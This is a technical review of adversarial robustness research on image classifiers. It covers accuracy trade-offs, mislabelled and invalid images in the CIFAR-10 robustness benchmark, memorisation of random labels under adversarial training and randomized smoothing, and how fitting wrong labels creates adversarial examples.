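More data does not always prevent adversarial training from lowering clean accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that the loss remains even with unlimited data when the classes are overlapping Gaussian distributions. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) finds that no classifier can avoid some robustness error, and proves that this unavoidable error is larger than the one on clean data.

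Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) are more optimistic in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. Nakkiran had earlier suggested that the conflict arises because the classifiers are too simple. Morris and colleagues allow a classifier of any shape and prove that the most robust decision boundary stays close to the most accurate one. The distance between them is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$ if the accurate boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it has corners.

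But their guarantee for finite data is hard to apply to images. It needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples for inputs with $d$ values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the required number of examples has more than 6,900 digits. Real images probably vary in far fewer ways than that, but the theorem does not account for this.

Experimental results are more encouraging. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained transformers, a different type of network, with TRADES and 50 million synthetic images. One network trained on only the original CIFAR-10 training set had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Training with nine synthetic images for every original one raised both figures by about 17 points, to 94.40% and 73.77%. Most of the first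 network's clean errors were therefore not an unavoidable result of making it robust.

Raising $\beta$ also did not consistently trade clean accuracy for robustness. Going from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 94.35% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.09 points. Going from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy to 93.07% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 70.69%.

Other results also show a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but its size varies. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), using a stronger attack during training with a method called ReBAT lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 77.57%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), giving clean images more weight in training raised the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10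 by 0.4 points and lowered its accuracy at 8/255 by 1.6 points. The same change improved both figures for a smaller network, ResNet-18.

Combining two networks can recover much of the lost clean accuracy. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. The top-ranked model's robust accuracy is 0.9 points higher, but its clean accuracy is 7.9 points lower.

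So the present gaps overstate how much accuracy a model must lose to become robust, though some loss may remain where classes truly overlap. The largest transformer that Wu and colleagues trained reaches 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, both higher than the RobustBench leader's. Its clean accuracy even exceeds that of the benchmark's undefended WideResNet-28-10. But the transformer is a different network trained on far more data, so training for robustness may still have reduced its clean accuracy. Measuring any such loss requires comparing it with the same transformer trained for as long on the same images without attacks.

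## Removing invalid images from the CIFAR-10 robustness benchmark

The leading CIFAR-10 network classifies 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack. Some of the other 2,629 may not be real mistakes, because the label may not fit the image. Some CIFAR-10 labels were wrong from the start. An attack can also make a horse look like a dog to people while staying within the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, and a classifier that then outputs "dog" is marked wrong even though people would choose the same label.

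In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who trained this network, judged 727 of the 2,629 attacked images invalid because the labelled class was no longer recognisable. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

### Wrong labels before any attack

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag 275 CIFAR-10 test images whose labels disagreed with a trained network's predictions. Five paid workers looked at each image, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. Under this rule, 54 labels were wrong, or 0.54% of the test set. For 18 of the 54, most workers preferred the class the algorithm suggested, and for 32 they reached no majority. The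 true number of errors may be higher, since nobody checked the images the algorithm did not flag.

A later data set, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 human votes for every CIFAR-10 test image. Guo (2026) reports in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that the official label differs from the most common vote for 0.8% of the images, or about 80. Even if the leading network got all 80 wrong under attack, removing them would raise its robust accuracy only to $7371/9920 = 74.3\%$. Most of the 5.8-point rise must therefore have another cause.

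ImageNet has far more errors. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 2,916 among its 50,000 validation labels (5.83%). Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole set from scratch and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. This count is not final, since Guo compared the relabelling with an earlier one and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

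### Three researchers and GPT-4 as judges

Bartoldson and colleagues saved the 2,629 images that their network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of their own research group sorted the images into the ten classes and marked each answer as low or high confidence. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, did the same. The three people also classified the original versions.

On average, people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25 percentage points less than for the originals. GPT-4 got 44% right. People's accuracy may have dropped more on the images that the attack changed. The network misclassified 632 test images without any attack, and AutoAttack by default returns such images unaltered. If Bartoldson and colleagues kept that default, almost a quarter of the "attacked" images were originals, and people's accuracy on the rest dropped by about 33 points on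 average. In that case, some of the 727 invalid images may have been unclear even before the attack.

Some right answers are lucky guesses. To allow for this, Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid only if at least two of the four judges got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. Suppose all four guess at random among ten classes, with low confidence. At least one of them is right with probability $1 - 0.9^4 = 34\%$, but at least two are right with probability

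$$1 - 0.9^4 - 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^3 = 5\%.$$

The rule therefore removes most lucky guesses on images that show nothing. It is more lenient when an image looks equally like its labelled class and one other. Each judge has an even chance of picking the label, and at least two do so with probability 69%. Many such images count as valid, so the rule may undercount doubtful images.

Bartoldson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of invalid image. A deceptive image clearly shows the wrong class, so most of the people shown it make the same mistake as the network. Deceptive images make up 39% of the 727 images (about 284) and often have features of birds, deer or dogs that are absent from the originals. An ambiguous image shows nothing clear enough to recognise.

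Deceptive images also weaken Yang and colleagues' argument, which requires classes to be well separated across every picture that people can recognise. This separation fails when a photograph of a horse lies within 8/255 of a picture that people call a dog. To reach 100% on the benchmark, a classifier would have to call the second picture a horse.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy on the attacked test set at 90.46%, which is the source of the claim that people misjudge about 10% of attacked images. The judges saw only the 2,629 images that fooled the network. The average person got about 1,675 of them right, and the calculation assumes that people would also get the other 7,371 right:

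$$\frac{7371 + 1675}{10{,}000} = 90.46\%.$$

The share of images judged invalid is lower, at 7.27%, because an image that one person misreads can still be clear to the others.

Bartoldson and colleagues note that the attack targeted their network, so the 90.46% measures only how often the right class is still visible, not how robust people are. An attack designed to fool people might lower the figure much further.

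Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to the results of their training runs to predict robust accuracy for larger networks and more training data. The curves level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. This matches the human figure, and they treat the match as support for both numbers. The match is suggestive, but most of the human figure consists of the network's own 7,371 correct answers, and a different network would have given the judges a different set of images.

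### Removing only errors

Removing $r$ images from the test set, all of them errors, changes the robust accuracy from $c/n$ to

$$A' = \frac{c}{n-r} = \frac{7371}{10{,}000-727} = 79.49\%.$$

This formula gives the same result for any 727 errors, even ones chosen at random, so the rise in the score is not evidence that the removed images were invalid. The only evidence for that comes from the three judges, who knew the images had been attacked and belonged to the group whose network they were rescoring. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three judges are few, and they put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could contribute. They do not defend the decision to screen only the errors.

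Answers that the benchmark counts as correct can be invalid too. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered MNIST digits until people read them as different digits. They tested a network that provably keeps its correct answer on 87% of the test images when each pixel changes by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, the network agreed with people on 60% of the images that an algorithm had altered and on 12% of those that the researchers had altered by hand. The benchmark would count the old label as correct even though people now saw another digit. The limit of 0.4 is almost 13 times the 8/255 limit used on CIFAR-10, so the problem should be smaller there.

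The next table shows how the rescored accuracy would change if judges also found some of the 7,371 correctly classified images invalid. The invalid shares are invented, except the last, which equals the share found among the misclassified images.

| Correct answers judged invalid (illustration) | Images left | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,273 | 79.5% |
| 5% | 8,904 | 78.6% |
| 10% | 8,536 | 77.7% |
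| 27.7% | 7,235 | 73.7% |

The real share is probably well below 27.7%, because a change that makes a horse look like a dog to people will often also change a robust network's prediction. Screening both the successful and failed attempts would then still raise the score, but by less than 5.8 points. To measure the share, an evaluator would have to save AutoAttack's failed attempts and mix them with the successful ones, so that the judges could not tell which images had fooled the network.

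Guo's work on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier model had failed to classify, shows how much one-sided corrections can raise accuracy. When Guo accepted the corrected labels in addition to the original ones, which can only turn errors into correct answers, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only the classes that annotators had found in the image, the model also lost credit for matching wrong labels. Its accuracy on the images that contain an ImageNet class then rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

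Another study found a much smaller difference. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, chose which CIFAR-10 images to set aside from the human votes alone, without looking at any network's answers. If $v_k$ is the share of voters who choose class $k$ and $y$ is the official label, the uncertainty of an image is

$$u = 1 - v_y + \max_{k \ne y} v_k.$$

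An image's uncertainty is 0 if all voters agree with the label and 2 if they all agree on a different one. If 60% of voters choose the labelled class and 30% choose the runner-up, it is 0.7. For the robust networks that Zhang and Evans took from RobustBench, the misclassified images had an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

Removing the 2% most uncertain images raised one network's robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. If the network had got all 200 of those images wrong, the result would have been 60.7%, only 0.3 points higher, so it must have got about 30 of them right. But these images were uncertain before the attack, and the result may not carry over to images that an attack has made uncertain.

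Zhang and Evans also estimated that a classifier with at least 8% clean error, and with errors as uncertain as those of current networks, can reach at most about 82% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The true limit could be higher, because their search may have missed arrangements of errors that allow greater robust accuracy.

### What to do with an invalid image

Removing an image also leaves open whether the network is robust on it. The judges see only the one successful picture that AutoAttack supplies for each test image, and another picture within the perturbation budget might fool the network while still looking like the original class. The network's robust accuracy on the full test set therefore lies between 73.71%, if such a picture exists for all 727 removed images, and $(7371 + 727)/10{,}000 = 80.98\%$, if it exists for none of them. The rescored 79.49% is much closer to the upper end.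 To narrow the range, an evaluator would have to attack the 727 images again and keep only pictures that people still label correctly.

Clean accuracy also needs to be recomputed, because it is an upper limit on robust accuracy only when both are measured on the same images. On the remaining 9,273 images, the network's clean accuracy could be anywhere from 93.2% to 100%, depending on how many of the removed images it misclassified without any perturbation.

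### Each network has its own invalid images

Attacks on robust networks can mislead people, though attacks on ordinary networks seldom do. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed altered ImageNet pictures to online workers for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine animal groups each picture belonged to. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 30, attacks on an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of the workers' answers, while attacks on an undefended network had little effect. The budget was large, about two and a half times the $\ell_2$ norm of a perturbation that changes every colour value by 8/255.

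*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect at 8/255 on two CIFAR-100 images. Most of a lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mistook an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the network had. This is weak evidence because there were only two images and a co-inventor of the defence showed them.

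More robust networks may therefore have more invalid images among their errors. If every developer removed a different set, their scores would come from different tests. A shared list would fix this, but it would favour the network used to create it. Suppose a rival also gets 7,371 images right under attack, including 200 of the 727 on the list. After removal, the rival scores $7171/9273 = 77.3\%$ and the original network 79.5%, although they were tied before. A fairer list would combine the invalid images from attacks on several networks and include those that the networks got right.

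### Corrected test sets and robustness scores

RobustBench still ranks this network by its score on all 10,000 images, and there seems to be no cleaned version of the CIFAR-10 robustness benchmark. Recent corrections apply to ordinary test sets. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) addresses wrong and missing labels in datasets such as CIFAR and ImageNet, and Volkov and colleagues have published their ImageNet annotations.

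Measuring robustness with corrected labels requires rerunning the attack, not just rescoring old results. If the official label is wrong and the network predicts the true class, AutoAttack counts the image as already misclassified and does not attack it. If an evaluator then corrects the label only in the scoring, the image counts as robust even though it was never attacked.

Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer attacks that produce only valid images. A smaller budget would produce fewer invalid images, but it would also exclude many valid attacks. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people noticed the alteration in over 80% of images at 8/255, but noticing an alteration is different from misreading the class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that always agrees with human labels is as hard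 as building a perfect classifier.

The remaining option is to use judges, but automated judges still make many mistakes. Guo asked two 2026 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to find wrong labels among ImageNet images that classifiers had failed on. When both models flagged a label as wrong, they were correct 86% of the time, but together they missed about a third of the wrong labels. On randomly chosen images, they missed more than half of the wrong labels.

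## Training defended networks on random labels

Wrong labels in a training set change the network itself, not just its measured accuracy as wrong test labels do. In the extreme case where every training label is random, the images contain no information about their labels, so a network can fit the training set only by memorising it, and its accuracy on new images should be at chance.

### Ordinary networks and random labels

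In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained undefended networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones, changing nothing else. The table shows their results without data augmentation or weight decay, two common measures against overfitting.

| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
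|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 100.0% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Test accuracy can show whether a network has learned anything about the pictures, but training accuracy cannot, because it is almost the same with true and random labels. The small Inception network's test accuracy was 76 points higher with true labels, and that gain came from the relation between pictures and labels.

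The result also holds on the larger ImageNet dataset, where Inception v3 fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on true ones. Networks still fitted random labels when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 images with pure noise.

They also prove that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can assign any labels to $n$ images of $d$ values each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is 103,072 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has.

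This was a problem for theories that explained good test accuracy by a limited ability to fit. One standard measure of that ability is Rademacher complexity. With two classes, each image $x_i$ gets a random label $s_i$ of 1 or −1. The complexity of a set $F$ of classifiers is the best agreement with these labels that any of them achieves, averaged over all random labellings:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\max_{f \in F} \frac{s_1 f(x_1) + \dots + s_n f(x_n)}{n}\right].$$

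The fraction is 1 when a classifier matches every random label. The theory limits test error to training error plus roughly this complexity, so when the complexity is near 1, the bound allows any test error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks are not a simple class of models, even in an effective sense, although they do well on natural data.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that when a network trains on random labels, its weights align with the main directions in which the images vary. This alignment can help if the network later trains on real labels. But a network's fit to random labels is a poor guide to how it handles new images. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on unseen inputs.

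Networks also memorise when the labels are true. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave each ImageNet training image a fixed random label in addition to its true one. The network was trained only on the true labels, while a separate output layer was trained to predict the random ones from the network's internal features. By the end of training, this layer predicted about 70% of them correctly, so the features could be used to identify many individual images. Suppressing this memorisation raised test accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet but lowered it on CIFAR-100.

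### PGD adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training makes memorising harder because the network must give the memorised label to an image and every allowed alteration of it. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the two best-known adversarial training algorithms could do this with random labels.

PGD adversarial training first runs PGD on each training image to raise the loss, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered images:

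$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i),$$

where $S(x_i)$ contains every image within the perturbation budget of $x_i$. TRADES instead minimises the loss on the clean image plus $\beta$ times a penalty for changing the prediction under attack. The label affects only the clean loss, because the penalty compares the network's prediction for the attacked image with its own prediction for the clean one.

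Dong and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with either PGD adversarial training or TRADES ($\beta = 6$), using ten-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. With true labels, both algorithms reached almost 100% accuracy on clean and attacked training images. With random labels, PGD adversarial training failed to converge, while TRADES again reached almost 100% on both. The same difference appeared with other network designs, with an $\ell_2$ budget, and on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, although TRADES did not quite reach 100% on SVHN.

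The next table gives the results for TRADES. Augmentation means random cropping and flipping of the training images.

| Labels and regularisation | Training, clean | Training, attacked | Test, clean | Test, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, none | 99.73% | 99.65% | 77.53% | 37.47% |
| True, augmentation and weight decay | 99.50% | 97.28% | 84.26% | 49.16% |
| Random, none | 99.80% | 99.55% | 9.79% | 0.15% |
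| Random, dropout | 99.15% | 92.23% | 9.04% | 0.17% |
| Random, augmentation and weight decay | 99.25% | 69.62% | 9.67% | 0.24% |

Without regularisation, robust accuracy on the training images was 99.65% with true labels and 99.55% with random labels. High robust accuracy on training images is therefore no evidence of robustness on new images. Even with true labels, robust accuracy was 62 percentage points lower on test images than on training images.

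The network trained on random labels matched about 979 of the 10,000 test labels by chance, but under attack it matched only 15, or 0.15%. If its predictions had been stable on new images, accuracy would have stayed near 10%, as it does for a classifier that always predicts "cat". TRADES had trained the network to give stable predictions, but that stability did not carry over to images outside the training set.

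Training on random labels could also reveal label leakage. A network trained this way has learned nothing useful about the classes, so if it scored well above 10% on attacked test images, the label information would have to come from the attack. TRADES shows no sign of such leakage.

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, regularisation did not significantly affect accuracy on clean training images, but augmentation with weight decay cut accuracy on attacked ones by 30 points. The researchers nevertheless conclude that regularisation does not significantly affect the ability to memorise attacked images. Accuracy may have dropped because the network needed longer training, since augmentation gives it many versions of each image to memorise.

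### Why PGD adversarial training did not converge

The same network design fitted the random labels with TRADES, so the network was large enough. Dong and colleagues also tried larger networks, FGSM in place of PGD, and different optimisers and learning rates, but adversarial training still did not converge. It converged only with a smaller perturbation budget, succeeding at 1/255 and failing at 2/255 and above.

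They attribute the failure to unstable gradients. Let $J(x, y, \theta)$ be the highest loss within the budget around $x$. Suppose that moving an image by a distance $r$ changes the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weights by at most $Kr$. Then for any two sets of weights,

$$\|\nabla_\theta J(x,y,\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta J(x,y,\theta_2)\| \le \|\nabla_\theta L(f_{\theta_1}(x),y) - \nabla_\theta L(f_{\theta_2}(x),y)\| + 2\varepsilon K.$$

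The proof uses the fact that the gradient of $J$ is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst allowed image. That image is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so its gradient differs from the one at $x$ by at most $\varepsilon K$. This difference occurs once for each of the two sets of weights, so it adds at most $2\varepsilon K$ in total.

As the two sets of weights approach each other, the first term on the right shrinks towards zero if the ordinary loss is smooth, but $2\varepsilon K$ stays the same. A tiny change in the weights can move the worst image to a different corner of the allowed region, which makes the gradient jump. The possible jump grows with the budget, which is consistent with the success at 1/255.

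The theorem limits how large the jumps can be but doesn't prove that they happen. It applies equally to training with true labels, which succeeds, and its assumption doesn't yield a matching result for TRADES. The evidence for instability therefore comes from measurements. When Dong and colleagues slightly shifted the weights of an untrained network, the gradient changed abruptly for PGD adversarial training and much more smoothly for TRADES and for ordinary training. During PGD adversarial training, the gradients for the same images also pointed in less similar directions from one pass through the data to the next.

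True labels probably help because many images of the same class push the weights in a common direction, which can outweigh the jumps, while random labels provide no common direction. TRADES avoids the problem by starting to memorise the labels before it makes the predictions stable. During its first 25 passes through the data, accuracy rose on clean training images but not on attacked ones.

Dong and colleagues tested this explanation by giving PGD adversarial training a similar start. They minimised

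$$(1-\gamma)\, L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \gamma \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i)$$

and gradually raised $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. Training on random labels now converged. At $\gamma = 1$ the loss is exactly that of PGD adversarial training, so weights that fit the random labels exist, but training from a random start does not find them.

The original failure depended on the path the optimiser took, so an evaluator who saw only that failure might have wrongly concluded that PGD adversarial training prevents memorisation. Undefended networks can fail similarly. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues turned on weight decay, the small AlexNet failed to converge on random labels.

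Theory also suggests that robust memorisation does not always require a larger network. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies how many parameters a network needs to fit any labels and keep its predictions constant within some distance of each training point. When that distance is small compared with the gap between differently labelled points, the network needs no more parameters than for ordinary memorisation, but the number grows as the distance increases.

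### Partly random labels and robust overfitting

Dong and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of random labels, until PGD adversarial training failed to converge at 80%. Even then, the labels still carried much information about the true classes. If each label has an 80% chance of being replaced by a class drawn uniformly from all ten, about 28% of the images in each class keep their true label, while each wrong label goes to about 8%.

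Early in ordinary training, correctly labelled images produced larger gradients than mislabelled ones, so the network learned from them first. In PGD adversarial training, the two kinds of image produced gradients of almost the same size. Dong and colleagues think the unstable gradients from mislabelled images overwhelmed the useful ones.

When training did converge, test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the random labels and then declined. A similar decline, called robust overfitting, occurs with the original labels. In one run of PGD adversarial training with a ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.74% at the best point to 41.84% at the end, while clean accuracy rose from 83.75% to 84.82%.

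Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the training labels, which assign complete certainty even to attacked images that lie close to another class. As evidence, they report that robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation budgets and that two separately trained networks had trouble with largely the same images. When they penalised the network for departing from the running average of its own earlier predictions, accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 50.59% to 49.62%.

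Dong, Liu and Shang (2022) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training creates wrong labels. It gives each attacked image the label of the original, even if the attack has made the picture ambiguous or turned it into something else, as in the images that Bartoldson and colleagues' judges rejected. To test this, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, with a budget of 16/255, and trained a new network on the results without further attacks. This network clearly overfitted, while networks trained on the clean images or on images with strong Gaussian noise did not. The comparison supports their argument but does not prove it, because adversarial perturbations differ from Gaussian noise in more than their effect on labels.

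Some training images seem to cause more of the overfitting than others. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 robust networks of each design, using six training methods and ten random seeds. They saved each network at its peak robust accuracy, then collected the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified. ResNet-18 had 5,217 such images, and the larger WideResNet-34-10 had 1,559. Since the larger network failed on fewer images, wrong labels cannot fully explain these errors. They also analysed a simplified two-layer network that learns from the predictions of another robust network. They prove that when those predictions are confident on images the two-layer network cannot learn robustly, it memorises noise, which eventually outweighs the useful features it has learned. Uncertain predictions on the same images suppress this memorisation.

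Random labels are also a demanding test for complexity measures, which are numbers computed from a trained network and meant to predict the gap between its training and test accuracy. In the TRADES runs without regularisation, the robust gap was 99.4 points with random labels and 62.2 with true ones, so a good measure should rate the network trained on random labels as much more complex. Dong and colleagues tried four measures, two based on the size of the weights, one on the curvature of the loss around the input images, and one on how quickly the adversarial loss rises when the weights change. Only the last was fairly reliable. The other three sometimes rated networks trained on random labels as less complex than those trained on true ones.

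### Randomized smoothing with random labels

Randomized smoothing is a defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network $h$, and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_y \; \mathbb{P}\big[h(x + \eta) = y\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has probability at least $p > 1/2$ when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the image, no perturbation of Euclidean length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, no perturbation shorter than 0.64 can change it. More noise can protect a larger region but makes the picture harder to recognise, so developers usually train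 the network on noisy images as well.

*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, by Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, examines whether training with noise limits what a network can learn. They model this training as a vote in which each training point helps decide the labels of the points around it, with less weight at greater distances. When the noise level $\sigma$ is small, every point keeps its own label. Above a critical value, a point can be outvoted by surrounding points of another class, so the network can no longer learn some labellings of the training set.

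To test this, they gave every MNIST image in the training and test sets a label drawn uniformly from the ten digits, with new labels for each of 30 trials. In each trial, they trained a small network for 200 passes through the data with Gaussian noise of a given $\sigma$, then measured its accuracy with and without smoothing at the same $\sigma$.

| Noise level | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
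|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% in every trial | about 10% |
| Increasing | falls steadily, and is lower with smoothing than without | stays at about 10% |

Only the training column is informative, since any classifier averages 10% on random test labels. Gao and colleagues attacked only networks trained on true labels, so the random-label runs measured only clean accuracy, despite what the brief description of the experiment earlier may suggest.

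In those tests, clean accuracy fell as the noise increased. Accuracy under attack was very low without noise, rose as noise was added, and fell again at higher levels, always staying below clean accuracy. The attack was a version of PGD adapted to smoothing, with $\ell_2$ budgets from 1.5 to 5 on MNIST. Networks trained with noise but used without smoothing were often about as robust as the smoothed ones, especially at low noise levels, although Gao and colleagues tested them with ordinary PGD.

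They conclude from the random-label runs that noise during training reduces the number of labellings a network can fit. They think this may be one reason for both the loss of clean accuracy and the smaller gap between training and test accuracy. They also note that smoothing itself should lower accuracy on random labels, because nearby images no longer tend to share a label.

The decline in training accuracy fits Gao and colleagues' theory, but the results of PGD adversarial training suggest that the optimiser may instead have failed to find a solution that exists. They cut the learning rate by 5% after every pass, so it was below 1% of its starting value for more than half of the training. Noisy images take longer to memorise, and the learning rate may have become too small before the networks could finish. Training for longer, or starting without noise and gradually adding it, could help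 separate the two explanations.

### How fitting wrong labels creates adversarial examples

Memorising wrong labels can also make a network vulnerable. If a training picture of a cat is labelled "dog" and the network fits that label, the picture is an adversarial example for any other cat picture within the perturbation budget of it. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) turned this observation into a theorem in *How benign is benign overfitting?*

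Suppose that $k$ balls of radius $\rho$ together contain a share $c_1$ of all images, that each ball contains images of only one class, and that a new image falls into any given ball with probability at least $c_2/k$. Each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$. The chance that a particular ball contains no mislabelled image among $m$ training images is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{\eta c_2}{k}\right)^m \le e^{-\eta c_2 m/k}.$$

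If $m \ge \frac{k}{\eta c_2}\log\frac{k}{\delta}$, this is at most $\delta/k$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every ball contains a mislabelled image. Two points in the same ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, so a classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial example within $2\rho$ of every image in the balls. Its error under attack is therefore at least $c_1$.

For example, suppose 100 equally likely balls cover all images and 1% of the labels are wrong. Then about 92,000 training images are enough to make every image vulnerable with 99% probability. Clean accuracy can still be nearly perfect, because the classifier needs to be wrong only at the mislabelled points.

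Experiments show the same pattern. Sanyal and colleagues built a training set by adding random noise to copies of one picture of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. Over a range of label noise rates, test error stayed close to zero while error under attack rose sharply. In the network's internal features, most adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training images of the other class. The network learned the correct labels first, and it had far fewer adversarial examples at that stage than after it had fitted the wrong labels.

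Adversarial training partly prevents a network from fitting wrong labels. After Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, an ordinary network still reached 100% training accuracy. An adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. They take this as evidence that robust training avoids fitting some of the noise, but the network seems to have fitted most of it. About 900 of the 9,000 random labels would have been correct by chance, so the network learned roughly 7,100 of the 8,100 wrong ones.

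A network that resists fitting wrong labels can also fail to fit rare but correctly labelled images, because they are hard to distinguish from mislabelled ones. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of very similar CIFAR-10 images, one from the training set and one from the test set, that an adversarially trained network misclassified and an ordinary network classified correctly. They suggest that failing to fit rare images explains part of the drop in clean accuracy from robust training.

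The theorem needs many images to lie close together. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumptions about balls and proved a result for any distribution of images within a bounded region. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover the region. With

$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

training images, any classifier that fits all the labels has an error of at least 25% under attacks of size $\rho$, again with probability at least $1-\delta$.

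But $N$ is enormous for images. The number of balls needed to cover all possible MNIST images at $\rho = 0.2$ has more than 500 digits, yet wrong labels visibly harm robustness with only MNIST's 60,000 training images. A better proof cannot close this gap without further assumptions, because Paleka and Sanyal construct an example in which a classifier fits every wrong label and stays robust almost everywhere, even with $1.01^d$ training points in $d$ dimensions. For $d = 3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 19 trillion training points.

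The TRADES results point to the same gap. If two training images with different random labels were within 16/255 of each other, no network could be robust on both at 8/255. The TRADES network appeared robust on 99.55% of training images under ten-step PGD, so very few of them can have such close neighbours. Test images are probably just as isolated, yet almost none of the answers the network got right by chance on them survived the attack. Mislabelled images within the budget therefore cannot be the main reason those answers failed.

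Paleka and Sanyal suspect that the way networks learn can lead them to fit a wrong label by changing their predictions over a wide region around the image instead of at a single point. They illustrate this with a simple two-dimensional example and conjecture that it holds for neural networks. For linear models, Hao and Zhang (2024) prove in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that the smallest-weight solution that fits noisy data is always vulnerable to attack in settings where its ordinary test error is low.

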